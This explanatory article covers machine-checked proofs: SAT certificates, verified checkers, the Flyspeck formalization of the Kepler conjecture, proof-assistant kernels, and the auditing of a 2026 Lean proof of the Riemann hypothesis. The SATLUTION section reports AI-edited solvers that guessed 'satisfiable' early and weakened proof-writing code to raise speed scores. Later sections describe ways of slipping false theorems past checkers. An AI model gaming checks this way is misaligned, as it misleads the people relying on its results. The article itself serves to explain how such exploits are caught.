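The paper describes proofs of this sort as, to a human, "a giant heap of random information". It does offer a partial explanation of why the coloring fails at 7,825. Once the color of 2,520 is fixed, 2,304 numbers have the same color in every valid coloring up to 7,824. Among them, 5,180 and 5,865 are both red, while 625 and 7,800 are both blue. But

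5,180² + 5,865² = 625² + 7,800² = 7,825²

so 7,825 can be neither red nor blue. Anyone can check this arithmetic by hand, but the claim that the four colors are forced still rests on the computer's search.

### Checkers with soundness proofs

A verified checker comes with a formal proof that it is sound. Heule, Hunt and colleagues describe one in *Efficient, Verified Checking of Propositional Proofs*. They built it in ACL2, which combines a programming language with a system for proving theorems about programs. DRAT-trim had checked one proof in about 1.5 seconds, but an early verified checker took about a week. That early checker stored its data in lists, could not process deletions and had to search during propagation. With LRAT hints and faster data structures, the new checker needed less than 3 seconds.

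Data structures greatly affected the time needed to check a harder log of 5.6 gigabytes. The first LRAT version took 5,342 seconds. Clearing out deleted clauses reduced this to 2,355 seconds, storing truth values in an array reduced it to 840, and reading the file in sections reduced it to 260. DRAT-trim took 20 minutes to produce the log, so the verified check added less than a quarter to that time.

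The soundness theorem for the earlier versions of the checker stated that any formula with an accepted proof is unsatisfiable, but it did not cover the code that reads the formula from a file. Heule, Hunt and colleagues imagine an "evil" parser that always returns the empty clause. The checker would then accept a proof for every input, and the theorem would still be true, because the empty clause is unsatisfiable. Their final version returns the formula it has read. A very simple program prints this formula to a new file, and the user compares it with the original.

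The checker that Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues built in Coq, a proof assistant since renamed Rocq, has this soundness theorem:

for every formula c and every O, if refute(c, O) = true, then c is unsatisfiable

Here O stands for the log and its hints, regardless of what produced them. Coq translates the checker into the programming language OCaml, so the trusted base includes this translation and the OCaml compiler.

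An earlier version of the paper reports a test of the Coq and ACL2 checkers on 225 LRAT logs, with a different time limit for each checker. The Coq checker verified 161 logs at about 3 megabytes per minute, and the ACL2 checker verified 212 at about 207 megabytes per minute. The ACL2 checker rejected 11 logs as invalid, although DRAT-trim had produced them after successfully processing the original proofs. Manual inspection confirmed that the smallest of these were invalid. The formulas may still be unsatisfiable, since DRAT-trim could have made the mistake while writing the hints.

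Peter Lammich's GRAT takes the same approach in Isabelle: an unverified program adds hints to the proof, and a verified one checks the result. The checker cake_lpr, by Yong Kiam Tan, Marijn Heule and Magnus Myreen, uses CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler. The soundness proof for cake_lpr covers its machine code, so users don't have to trust the compiler. All four checkers still depend on proof assistants, which have had errors too.

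### When checkers departed from the definition

For years, the standard DRAT checkers did not follow the definition of DRAT. *Complete and Efficient DRAT Proof Checking* (Rebola-Pardo and Cruz-Filipe, 2018) explains that the checkers ignored instructions to delete unit clauses, in which all literals but one are already false. These deletions would have disrupted the data structures that made the checkers fast.

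The checkers were still sound. They tested each new clause against the formula they actually held, so reaching the empty clause still proved the original formula unsatisfiable. But they accepted some logs that were wrong by the definition, in which a later step used a clause that the log had deleted. They could also reject correct logs, because a clause that should have been deleted could block a RAT step.

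Rebola-Pardo and Cruz-Filipe wrote a checker that could work either way and ran it on 44 logs from four solvers. It accepted all 44 when it ignored these deletions but only 18 when it followed the definition. They conjecture that many solvers had inherited the same faulty code for writing logs. The solvers and checkers departed from the definition in compatible ways, so ordinary use did not expose the problem.

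### Proofs that are too long

Some formulas are hard for a solver even though people find them obvious. The pigeonhole formulas state that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with no two sharing a hole. For 11 pigeons and 10 holes, the formula has only 110 variables and 561 clauses. Yet Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the length of a refutation using only resolution, the rule that derives "A or B" from "x or A" and "not x or B", grows exponentially with n. RUP steps do not avoid this growth, because each one abbreviates a short series of resolution steps.

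DRAT can avoid it in principle, because RAT steps can introduce new variables as abbreviations, and Stephen Cook showed in 1976 that such abbreviations allow short proofs of the pigeonhole principle. The solver still has to find the right abbreviations. Czerner, Esparza and colleagues note in *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* (2026) that the largest certificates at recent competitions are approaching a terabyte, which is a problem for a client with little computing power that sends its formula to a remote solver.

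Pseudo-Boolean logs are better suited to the pigeonhole problem because their steps can express counting arguments. They represent true as 1 and false as 0, and combine inequalities much as the certificates for linear programs do. Suppose there are three pigeons and two holes, and let x, y and z be 1 if the first, second and third pigeons, respectively, are in a certain hole, and 0 otherwise. Since no two pigeons can share the hole, x + y ≤ 1, x + z ≤ 1 and y + z ≤ 1. Adding these gives 2(x + y + z) ≤ 3. Dividing by 2 gives x + y + z ≤ 1.5, which can be rounded down to x + y + z ≤ 1 because the left side is a whole number. The same is true of the other hole, so the two holes hold at most two pigeons in total. But each of the three pigeons needs a hole, so the total must also be at least three, which is a contradiction.

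The SAT Competition, an annual contest between solvers, accepts such logs. Its 2026 documentation covers the checker VeriPB and a verified counterpart, CakePB. PB26, a 2026 contest for pseudo-Boolean solvers, adopted a completely rewritten VeriPB with a new proof format.

Other work aims to avoid storing huge logs or checking them on one machine. *Certifying Incremental SAT Solving* (Fazekas, Pollitt and colleagues, 2024) proposed a certificate format and checkers for incremental solvers, which answer a series of related questions about a changing formula and had long lacked suitable certificates. In January 2026 the research group SAtRes announced, in *TACAS'26*, a method for checking such proofs in real time while many processors are still solving. In July the group presented PalRUP, a format for producing and checking a proof in parallel (SAtRes, 2026).

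### Whether the clauses express the problem

A valid log proves that a set of clauses is unsatisfiable, but not that the clauses describe Pythagorean triples. Heule, Kullmann and Marek generated their clauses with a 19-line C program, short enough for a person to check by reading.

If the program had missed a triple, the result would still hold, because adding the missing clauses to an unsatisfiable set cannot make it satisfiable. But if it had included three numbers that are not a triple, the extra clauses might have caused the contradiction, and the theorem could be false even though the log was valid. For the numbers up to 7,824, this risk is easy to avoid because one can check the coloring directly against the triples, without using the clauses.

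*Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) had already verified the million refutations with a program extracted from Coq, assuming the encoding was correct. The logs took up 175 terabytes, or 389 with hints. In *Formally Verifying the Solution to the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem*, Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp then removed that assumption. They stated the original problem in Coq, defined its translation into clauses and proved that any valid coloring of all the whole numbers would satisfy those clauses. They also proved that the simplifications and the division into cubes were sound.

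Their whole formalization has fewer than 2,000 lines. Preparing the logs took 1,379 CPU days and the verified checks took 2,608, so nearly all the work was computation. They found no flaw in the original proof.

The encoding was a much larger part of the work for empty hexagons. Any 30 points in the plane, no three on a line, include six that form a convex hexagon with none of the other points inside. Heule and Manfred Scheucher had proved this theorem with a SAT solver and 17,300 CPU hours. Subercaseaux, Nawrocki and colleagues (2024) write in *Formal Verification of the Empty Hexagon Number* that the argument connecting the formula to the geometry was only a sketch, with several gaps.

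Points in the plane can have infinitely many positions, so the formula cannot contain their coordinates. It records instead whether each three points p, q and r, taken in that order, turn clockwise or counterclockwise. This is the sign of a determinant:

(qₓ − pₓ)(r_y − p_y) − (q_y − p_y)(rₓ − pₓ)

The turns contain enough information because six points form an empty convex hexagon exactly when every triangle with corners among them is empty, and the turns determine whether a point lies inside a triangle. Heule and Scheucher had left this last equivalence implicit, as is usual in the field, but Subercaseaux and colleagues found it nontrivial to prove in Lean.

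The turns also constrain each other. If p, q, r and s run from left to right, and both p, q, r and q, r, s turn counterclockwise, then p, r, s does too. Subercaseaux and colleagues proved a number of such rules. They also proved that one can assume a convenient arrangement of the points, which greatly reduces the search. These proofs gave them a verified encoder, a program with a proof that any 30 points without an empty hexagon would yield an assignment satisfying its formula. They gave the formula to a SAT solver and checked the log with a verified checker. The formula has no satisfying assignment, so any 30 points must contain an empty hexagon.

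A reader can now learn what was proved from a few Lean definitions, of a convex set of points and an empty shape, without reading the optimized formula. The reader must still trust Lean, the separate log checker and the transfer of the formula between them.

### Competition rules and solvers written by AI

The SAT Competition has required certificates for its contests on unsatisfiable formulas since 2013, according to its *Certified UNSAT* page (2020). It later dropped older resolution formats because no recent participant had shown interest in them. In 2026 every solver in the Main track must write a proof, and the competition's *Output Format* lists verified checkers for several formats, including cake_lpr, GRAT and CakePB. Entrants choose the checker. Under the *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers*, a wrong answer or a wrong certificate leads to disqualification.

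This infrastructure also made it practical to let AI models rewrite solvers. Yu, Liang and colleagues built SATLUTION, described in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025), in which language models repeatedly edited complete solvers with tens of thousands of lines of code. They started from five solvers from the 2024 competition and ran 70 rounds. Each new version first had to compile and solve 115 easy formulas. It then ran on harder formulas with known answers, while other programs checked every satisfying assignment and every DRAT proof. Only versions that passed went on to the speed tests.

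Four versions failed the checks on answers or proofs, and 11 others crashed on some formulas. Yu and colleagues ran the best remaining version and the 2025 competition's winner on their own machines, where they solved 347 and 334 of that year's formulas, respectively. The models had worked only with solvers and formulas from 2024, so they had not tuned the code to the 2025 formulas.

Failures were more frequent in an early trial without fixed written rules. Seven of 20 rounds failed, and another eight produced much slower solvers. Some edits made the solver guess "satisfiable" before it finished searching, and others weakened the code that produces proofs. Both kinds of edit could improve a speed score if nobody checked the answers.

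Yu and colleagues report that no version of the solver that passed the checks misclassified a competition formula. But a solver with more than 10,000 lines of new code could still misclassify a different formula, so each new answer still needs checking.

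## The Kepler conjecture and the small kernel of a proof assistant

The Pythagorean triples proof is almost entirely computation, so a log of clauses can record it. Most mathematical proofs also contain pages of argument that no SAT solver could log. To check those by machine, mathematicians write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language, and a program called a proof assistant checks every step. The Kepler conjecture was a hard test of this method because its proof combined 300 pages of mathematics with computations that the referees could not fully check.

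In 1611, Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. That arrangement, called the face-centered cubic packing, fills π/√18 of space, or about 74 percent.

Thomas Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture in August 1998. Hales (2024) recalls in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that twelve referees worked on it for years, until they were exhausted and quit. They had found no error, but Adams reports in *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* that they could say only that they were "99% certain". The full proof appeared in 2006. Hales wrote well over 50,000 lines of code, and Ferguson, who independently repeated many of the calculations, wrote another 137,000 (Hales, Harrison and colleagues, 2009, *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*).

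### From infinitely many balls to three computations

The proof cuts space into cells around the balls, which reduces the problem to one ball and its near neighbors. A planar graph records how the neighbors are arranged. Hales showed that any counterexample would produce a "tame" graph, one that satisfies a long list of technical conditions. One program lists all the tame graphs, and a second shows that none of them comes from a real arrangement of balls. A third program proves nearly a thousand inequalities that the argument needs.

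The second program replaces nonlinear conditions with weaker linear ones. Suppose a graph required x + x² ≤ 3 and x ≥ 2. Writing y for x² gives x + y ≤ 3, x ≥ 2 and y ≥ 4, which is impossible because x + y would be at least 6. If the weaker conditions have no solution, neither do the original ones. For about half of the graphs, the linear conditions had a solution, so the program had to split the problem into cases. The certificates are multipliers, like those for linear programs in LEDA.

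The third program uses interval arithmetic, which computes with ranges instead of single numbers. For example, it can be used to prove that x − arctan x is positive for every x from 1 to 2. Over that range, arctan x lies between 0.78 and 1.11, so subtracting the ranges puts x − arctan x between −0.11 and 1.22. This doesn't prove the inequality, because the result includes negative numbers. A better method starts from the midpoint, where the function is at least 0.517. Bounds on the first and second derivatives show that the function changes by at most 0.409 between the midpoint and any other point, so it is always at least 0.108. When this method fails too, the program cuts the range into smaller pieces and repeats the calculation on each. Hales's inequalities have up to six variables, so the number of pieces can be very large.

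### The Flyspeck project

In January 2003 Hales announced a project to write a formal proof and named it Flyspeck, after the initials of "formal proof of Kepler". He estimated it would take twenty years of work. A large international team finished in 2014, after about that much work.

The team used two proof assistants, HOL Light for most of the project and Isabelle for the tame graphs. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, report these computing times:

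| Part | Proof assistant | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical text | HOL Light | about 5 hours |
| 43,078 linear programs | HOL Light | about 15 hours |
| List of 18,762 tame graphs | Isabelle | a few hours |
| Nonlinear inequalities, in more than 23,000 pieces | HOL Light | about 5,000 processor-hours |

Checking the inequalities took so long because HOL Light did all their arithmetic by logical inference instead of using the processor's arithmetic. A second run on other machines, at Radboud University in the Netherlands, gave identical results.

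Hales divided the text into about 700 lemmas and offered a cash bounty for each. Adams, who worked on the project, writes that Hales reran each contributor's script and accepted it if it proved the agreed statement and added no axioms. Hales did not have to judge the contributors' skill or follow their reasoning. About ten people had work accepted, and their scripts differ greatly in style. Some commands have Vietnamese names because one of the main groups worked in Hanoi.

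### What the formalization found

The team corrected hundreds of small errors. The most serious was in a step of the original proof that slides a group of points across a sphere until a new edge forms in the graph. Hales had overlooked the possibility that another point might block the movement first. The 2009 revision proves that this cannot happen. The team, not the proof assistant, found the gap while preparing a more detailed text for formalization.

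Formalization also exposed a bug in the Java program that listed the tame graphs. The faulty code had not run in the original proof, so the original list was correct. But the bug made the program miss two graphs in an early draft of the revised proof.

Flyspeck verified a revised proof of the same theorem, not the 1998 proof. Hales had rewritten the argument around a different way of dividing space that Christian Marchal introduced in 2007, and the team used an entirely new collection of inequalities. Hales and colleagues therefore do not claim that the original text or code is free of errors.

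### A proof as an object

The kernel is the small part of a proof assistant that accepts or rejects a proof. In systems such as Lean and Rocq, a statement is a type, and a proof of it is an object of that type. A type is a category of objects, such as whole numbers or functions from whole numbers to whole numbers. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B.

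Here is a complete proof in Lean's notation:

```
fun (a : A) (b : B) => a
```

The function takes a proof of A and a proof of B and returns the first. It proves "A implies (B implies A)", which is the type A → (B → A). To check proofs about "implies", a kernel needs only three rules:

- if we assume that x has type A, then x has type A
- if t has type B whenever x has type A, then the function that takes x to t has type A → B
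- if f has type A → B and t has type A, then f applied to t has type B

In the example, we assume that a has type A and b has type B. The inner function takes b and returns a, so its type is B → A. The outer function takes a and returns the inner function, so its type is A → (B → A). This matches the statement, so the kernel accepts the proof. If the inner function returned b instead, the outer function would have type A → (B → B), and the kernel would reject it as a proof of the original statement. Real kernels have more rules, such as those for "for all" and induction, but they still check a proof by computing its type and comparing it with the statement.

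People use tactics to build long proof objects instead of writing them by hand. A tactic is a program that breaks a goal into smaller goals and constructs the proof piece by piece. A tactic may contain bugs, a search program may try thousands of steps at random, and an AI model may write the whole script. The kernel checks the finished proof in every case, so none of these programs is part of the trusted base.

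Flyspeck relied heavily on certificates found by unverified programs. For each inequality, a search program chose how to divide the ranges and how many digits to use, and HOL Light then proved the inequality using those choices. An ordinary linear programming package found the multipliers, and another unverified program adjusted them so that the sums came out exactly.

### Storing the whole proof or only the theorem

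The Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn built the first system of this kind, Automath, in the late 1960s. Its users had to write their proofs in so much detail that Barendregt calls the work somewhat painful. Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk later defined the de Bruijn criterion as "the possibility of independent checking by a small program" (quoted in Paulson 2022, *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*). To meet it, a proof assistant has to produce the full proof, as Automath did and Rocq does. Anyone who distrusts the assistant can then write their own program to check that proof.

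Full proofs can be enormous. In 1972 the computer scientist Robin Milner was working on a proof assistant called Stanford LCF, whose proofs filled the computer's memory. Dozens of researchers shared the machine, and it could address little more than a megabyte. Milner designed the next version, Edinburgh LCF, to carry out each step of a proof but store only the resulting theorems. Mike Gordon, who worked on these systems, compared this to a lecturer with a small blackboard who rubs out earlier steps to make room for later ones.

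For this to be safe, no program may create a theorem except by proving it. Milner made "theorem" an abstract type in the programming language, which means that only the functions in the kernel can create values of that type. Each function carries out one rule of inference. In such a system, the earlier example takes three calls:

1. *assume A* returns the theorem A ⊢ A, in which the assumptions stand to the left of the sign ⊢
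2. *discharge B* turns this into A ⊢ B → A
3. *discharge A* turns that into ⊢ A → (B → A), which has no assumptions left

The system can discard each theorem once it has derived the next. Other programs can examine theorems and pass them to the kernel's functions, but if they try to construct one directly, the programming language reports a type error. HOL Light follows this design and has ten rules of inference and three axioms. Adams counted about 1.3 billion applications of its rules in the main part of Flyspeck.

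Paulson, who worked on LCF and later helped to create Isabelle, describes the de Bruijn criterion and the LCF design as alternatives. Under the de Bruijn criterion, skeptics need to trust only the logic and a checker of their own. With an LCF system, they have to trust its kernel because it produces no certificate to check elsewhere, but the system never has to store a huge proof. Paulson notes that advocates of the de Bruijn criterion can sound morally superior, although users of Coq (now Rocq) have many tricks for keeping stored proofs small.

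The choice is less stark in practice, because one can modify an LCF system to record its steps. Adams did this for the main part of Flyspeck, and the compressed record is only 159 megabytes. In *Flyspecking Flyspeck* (November 2025), Chow asked Lean's users whether Lean 4 could also export its proofs for a separate program to check. The question came up again in a dispute in 2026. Chow pointed out that two separate checkers are not fully independent if both rely on the same library for arithmetic with large numbers.

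Neither design requires anyone to read the script that a person or an AI wrote, but Paulson would still like scripts to be readable. Mathematicians may want some assurance that does not depend on a computer, and a reader following a proof may notice that a definition is wrong when the steps do not go as expected.

### How small the kernels are

Adams compared versions of several systems from about 2014 to 2016. The logical core is the code that implements the rules and axioms. The core system adds other basic functions, such as reading and displaying formulas.

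| System | Logical core (lines) | Core system (lines) |
|---|---|---|
| HOL Light | 900 | 2,300 |
| HOL Zero | 1,250 | 3,900 |
| Isabelle | hard to separate | about 18,000 |
| Coq | about 13,100 | about 46,600 |

Such counts depend on which code is treated as part of the kernel. *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013) gives 430 lines for HOL Light's kernel because it leaves out some supporting code that Adams includes. Coq's core is larger partly because its logic is richer. For example, it has to check that recursive functions always finish. Coq's separate proof checker, Coqchk, has more than 7,500 lines, some of which it shares with Coq itself.

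*Accepted proofs* (2023) cites Hales's estimate that commercial software has about one bug per hundred lines, and extremely careful software perhaps one per 10,000. At the lower rate, we would expect about 0.1 bugs in HOL Light's logical core and 1.3 in Coq's. This is only a rough guide, since few programs receive as much scrutiny as a kernel, but the size of the kernel does seem to matter. Adams lists four ways people had derived contradictions in Coq 8.4, one of them involving types with more than 255 constructors. Adams also lists a contradiction in a 2013 version of Isabelle. Developers usually fix such flaws within weeks. *Accepted proofs* warns against the common mistake of treating "reliable" as "free from error".

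### Auditing the statement

A correct kernel guarantees only that the formal statement follows from the axioms. To find out whether Flyspeck proved the Kepler conjecture, someone has to read the statement. In ordinary notation it is:

for every packing V there is a number c such that, for every r ≥ 1, the number of points of V within distance r of the origin is at most πr³/√18 + cr²

Here V is the set of the balls' centers. The balls have radius 1, so V is a packing if its points are all at least 2 apart.

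Density does not appear in the statement, but we can recover it. Each ball has volume 4π/3 and the container has volume 4πr³/3, so if there are N centers in the container, the ratio of the balls' total volume to the container's is N/r³. The theorem bounds this ratio by π/√18 + c/r. As r grows, c/r approaches zero and leaves Kepler's bound. The extra term is necessary because a single ball completely fills a container of radius 1. Hales and colleagues left density out of the statement so that readers would not also have to check a formal theory of volume.

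The statement still uses terms such as π, square root and distance, and a mistake in any of their definitions would change its meaning. The team therefore proved a further theorem that lists familiar properties of these terms. For π, it says that for every n

|π/4 − (1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − … ± 1/(2n + 1))| ≤ 1/(2n + 3)

Only the usual π satisfies this for all n, so someone who knows the series can confirm that the formal π is the right number without studying how HOL Light defines it.

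### Auditing the joins

Proving the whole theorem took more than one run of a proof assistant. The main HOL Light session proved that the Kepler conjecture is true *if* the nonlinear inequalities hold and the list of tame graphs is complete. Those two conditions were proved outside that session.

The team proved the inequalities in about 600 separate HOL Light sessions. HOL Light normally does not accept a theorem from another session, so the team built a modified version that does, but only if the theorem's full history (all the definitions, types and axioms behind it) is the same in both sessions. Otherwise the same word could have different meanings in the two sessions. The program compares histories using a short code computed from each, called an MD5 hash. Cryptographers have known since 2004 how to make two different files with the same MD5 hash, so this check protects better against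 accidental mismatches than against deliberate tampering.

The list of tame graphs came from Isabelle, and Hales calls the connection between Isabelle and HOL Light the weakest link of the project. His team translated the Isabelle theorem and all its definitions into HOL Light by hand, and HOL Light assumes the result without proving it. If the translators made a mistake, the main HOL Light session could rely on something that Isabelle never proved. The translation involves no mathematical reasoning, and both systems generated their lists of graphs from the same file, but people still have to compare the two versions. Isabelle also sped up its part by converting definitions into an ordinary program and running it, so that program's compiler must be trusted too. In unpublished work from 2018, Hales's colleagues began moving the classification into HOL Light, where they expect the check to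 take about 3,000 hours.

Adams carried out a partial audit, which he notes was not independent because he had worked on Flyspeck. He replayed the recorded steps of the main text in a bare version of HOL Light, which took half an hour, and in HOL Zero, a system he had designed for such checks, which took six hours. Both replays produced the same final theorem, and HOL Zero's list of axioms contained no additions. Adams then began to review the definitions behind the theorem's statement.

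HOL Light's scripts are programs in the language OCaml, which had features that could get around the kernel, so there was good reason to replay the steps instead of just rerunning the scripts. *Formalising Mathematics In Simple Type Theory* (2018) explains that users' mistakes cannot make HOL Light produce false theorems, but malicious code can. For example, a program could take the theorem "T", for true, and overwrite the stored letter with "F". Adams shows how to do this in five lines that restore the letter afterward and leave no trace.

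Adams also hid a false theorem in a genuine piece of Flyspeck. He changed a formula's exponent from 2 to 4 and inserted a harmless-looking definition. A helper function in Flyspeck's own code then relabeled the definition as the theorem x⁴ = x², and HOL Light accepted the altered script. Hardly anyone would spot this among half a million lines, but the relabeling fails in the version of HOL Light that records proofs, which would have stopped with an error. Adams therefore advises auditors to assume malicious intent. The advice also suits scripts written by an AI system that keeps trying until the checker accepts.

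### Who checks the checker?

If we use a program to check proofs, we seem to need another to check that program, and so on forever. De Bruijn's answer was to make the proof checker simple enough for people to read. This is possible because logic has few rules. Barendregt says a logician could write such a formal system from memory in a couple of pages. HOL Light's kernel is longer than that, but many computer scientists, logicians and mathematicians, including Hales, have read it.

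But readers miss errors, so it also helps to repeat the check in another system. A bug in HOL Light would then matter only if HOL Zero also wrongly accepted the same proof. This is less likely if the two programs were written by different people and share no important code.

A proof assistant can also verify a kernel, even its own. *Developments in Formal Proofs* (Hales, 2014) describes how John Harrison did this for HOL Light. For the logical part, he interprets every type as a set. The type of truth values becomes a set with two elements, and a type of functions becomes the set of all such functions. He then confirms that the axioms are true under this interpretation and that each rule derives only true statements from true statements. "False" is not true under the interpretation, so no proof can end with it. The rest of the work shows that the kernel's code carries out these rules correctly.

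Gödel's second incompleteness theorem limits this approach. A consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency if it includes basic arithmetic and a program can list its axioms. But it may be able to prove that a weaker system is consistent. Harrison therefore extended HOL Light with an axiom asserting that a very large type exists, and proved in the extended system that ordinary HOL is consistent. Someone who doubts HOL has even more reason to doubt the extension, so this proof will not persuade them that the logic is sound. A proof without the extra axiom would not persuade them either, because an inconsistent system can prove anything, including its own consistency.

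Self-verification is more useful for finding programming errors, which are more likely than a contradiction in a logic that people have studied for decades. A faulty kernel might wrongly approve the proof of its own correctness, so researchers translated the proof into HOL Zero and another system, HOL4, and both accepted it.

Harrison verified the kernel but not OCaml, the language it runs in, so his proof did not rule out tricks like overwriting a letter in a string. A later project wrote a HOL kernel in CakeML, a language with a verified compiler that is also used for the SAT checker cake_lpr. The proof for this kernel covers the addition of new definitions and closes the gaps that OCaml had left open. Because the compiler is verified too, the proofs extend almost all the way from the rules of logic to the machine code.

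No such proof can cover the hardware, because a proof can only describe an idealized machine. Hales mentions stray particles that flip bits in memory, at a rate that depends partly on altitude. The practical remedy is to run the check again on other machines. At least three groups have done so for all of Flyspeck: the original team, the computer scientist Josef Urban, and an anonymous referee.

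## The Riemann hypothesis: checking a proof too long to read

Flyspeck's half a million lines of proof scripts took people about twenty years of work. In 2026 AI models began to produce much longer proof scripts in days. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, for which Anthropic generated 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. Mathematicians already had a readable proof of that theorem, but when Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, they had only the Lean code.

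The hypothesis concerns the zeta function. For a complex number s whose real part is greater than 1, it is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

There is only one smooth way to extend this function to all other complex numbers except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, called the trivial zeros. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that every other zero has real part 1/2. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, explains that the conjecture, if true, would put the tightest possible limit on the error in the standard estimate of how many primes lie below a given number. Mathematicians have published thousands of results that assume the conjecture is true.

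### A proof without a paper

Alpöge found the proof with Claude, as he had the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. He published an archive of Lean files and a four-page note that describes the mathematics only in fragments. The archive has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of it. Someone reading one line per second without stopping would need 201 days. According to Maier, the code has no comments, and Alpöge did not publish the prose version he drafted with Claude because it ran past 250,000 pages. Alpöge also wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

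Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard had explained how to judge such a release in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Buzzard's advice takes the form of four questions:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four questions in the proof's favor and certified the proof as correct.

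### Reading the statement

Only the first question requires a mathematician's judgment. Alpöge's main theorem uses a one-line definition that was already in Mathlib. It states that every complex number meeting three conditions has real part 1/2. These are its parts, in order:

- `def RiemannHypothesis : Prop` names the definition and marks it as a statement, which may be true or false. Defining it proves nothing.
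- `∀ (s : ℂ)` means "for every complex number s".
- `riemannZeta s = 0` limits the claim to zeros of the zeta function.
- `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` means that s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so this excludes exactly the trivial zeros.
- `s ≠ 1` excludes the point where the zeta function has no value.
- `s.re = 1 / 2` is the conclusion, that the real part of s is one half. Lean rounds division of natural numbers down, which would make 1/2 equal to 0, but a real part is a real number, so here the fraction has its usual meaning.

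Each exclusion makes the theorem easier to prove, so a reader should mainly check that the definition doesn't exclude too much. The definition excludes only the trivial zeros and the point 1.

The reader also needs to know that `riemannZeta` is the right function. Loeffler announced the construction behind it, about 800 lines long, in *Riemann zeta* (March 2023). Mathlib contains proofs that the function equals the infinite sum wherever the real part of s is greater than 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Only one function has both properties, so readers can identify it without studying how Mathlib constructs it, much as Flyspeck's readers could identify π from a series.

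The clause `s ≠ 1` was missing at first. Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed the omission, according to Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). Functions in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib's zeta function has an arbitrary value at 1. If that value had been 0, the point 1 would have counted as a zero with real part 1, and anyone could have disproved the formal statement in a few lines without disproving the Riemann hypothesis itself. The value is (γ − log 4π)/2, where γ is Euler's constant, or about −0.98. The clause therefore doesn't affect whether the statement is true, but it saves readers from having to work that out.

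### Why the definition's age mattered

Alpöge and Claude used a definition that others had written in 2023, so they could not have shaped it, even by accident, to suit the proof. It could still have contained a mistake that an AI system could exploit, a danger Loeffler and Stoll warned about, so it also mattered that other people had examined it. Loeffler and Stoll published their account in a peer-reviewed journal in July 2025. That December, in the discussion that Rute (2025) began in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, the mathematician Elliot Glazer proposed a website where anyone could submit a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for automatic checking. He thought that people had thoroughly scrutinized at least this statement by then.

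Few other famous problems are as easy to state in Lean as the Riemann hypothesis. Buzzard notes that a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, needed more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. Someone has to check those lines before anyone can rely on a proof.

Alpöge's archive also proves four theorems about Dirichlet L-functions, which resemble the zeta function but multiply the terms of the sum by a repeating pattern of numbers. Mathlib defines these functions but does not include the statements of the four theorems. Those came with the archive, so readers had to examine them from scratch. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein published the statements with an explanation of each, linked from Rubinstein (2026), *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. "Generalized" in that title covers only Dirichlet L-functions. The name often refers to wider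 families of functions, for which the archive proves nothing.

### Compiling the code and listing its axioms

Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but his computer ran out of memory. He declined to comment on the proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Dozens of people compiled the archive for the Riemann hypothesis within a day. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, one of the first, reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors by 16:43 UTC on the day of the release.

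Successful compilation proves little by itself. This file compiles too:

```
import Mathlib
axiom shortcut : RiemannHypothesis
theorem riemannHypothesis : RiemannHypothesis := shortcut
```

It assumes the hypothesis as an axiom and then cites it. The command `#print axioms` exposes this by listing every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or indirectly. Sutherland found that all five of Alpöge's theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat related objects as equal, as when they count 1/2 and 2/4 as one number. `Classical.choice` picks an element from any collection known to have one.

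A participant in Rute's discussion recalls that some proofs published with the AI model DeepSeek-Prover V2 were false. A bug in an old version of Lean had silently filled gaps with `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof, and an audit of the axioms would have revealed this. But such an audit can fail if a program tampers with Lean while the code compiles. In 2023 the Lean user Jannis Limperg produced a proof of "False" that `#print axioms` did not detect. Another user suggested rechecking the compiled files with Lean's kernel, without rerunning the code that had built them.

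### Matching the theorem to the statement

A theorem may have the right name but state something else. A file could define its own `RiemannHypothesis` as something trivial, or change the meaning of a term that the definition indirectly depends on. No one could rule this out by reading through 17 million lines.

Lean's *Comparator* documents a tool that Lean's developers wrote for this problem. Someone the user trusts writes a challenge file that imports only trusted definitions and states the theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof. The tool compiles the challenge and the submitted solution separately. It then compares everything the statement relies on in each, from `RiemannHypothesis`, the zeta function and the complex numbers down to Lean's most basic definitions. It also confirms that the solution uses only permitted axioms, then passes the proof to the kernel.

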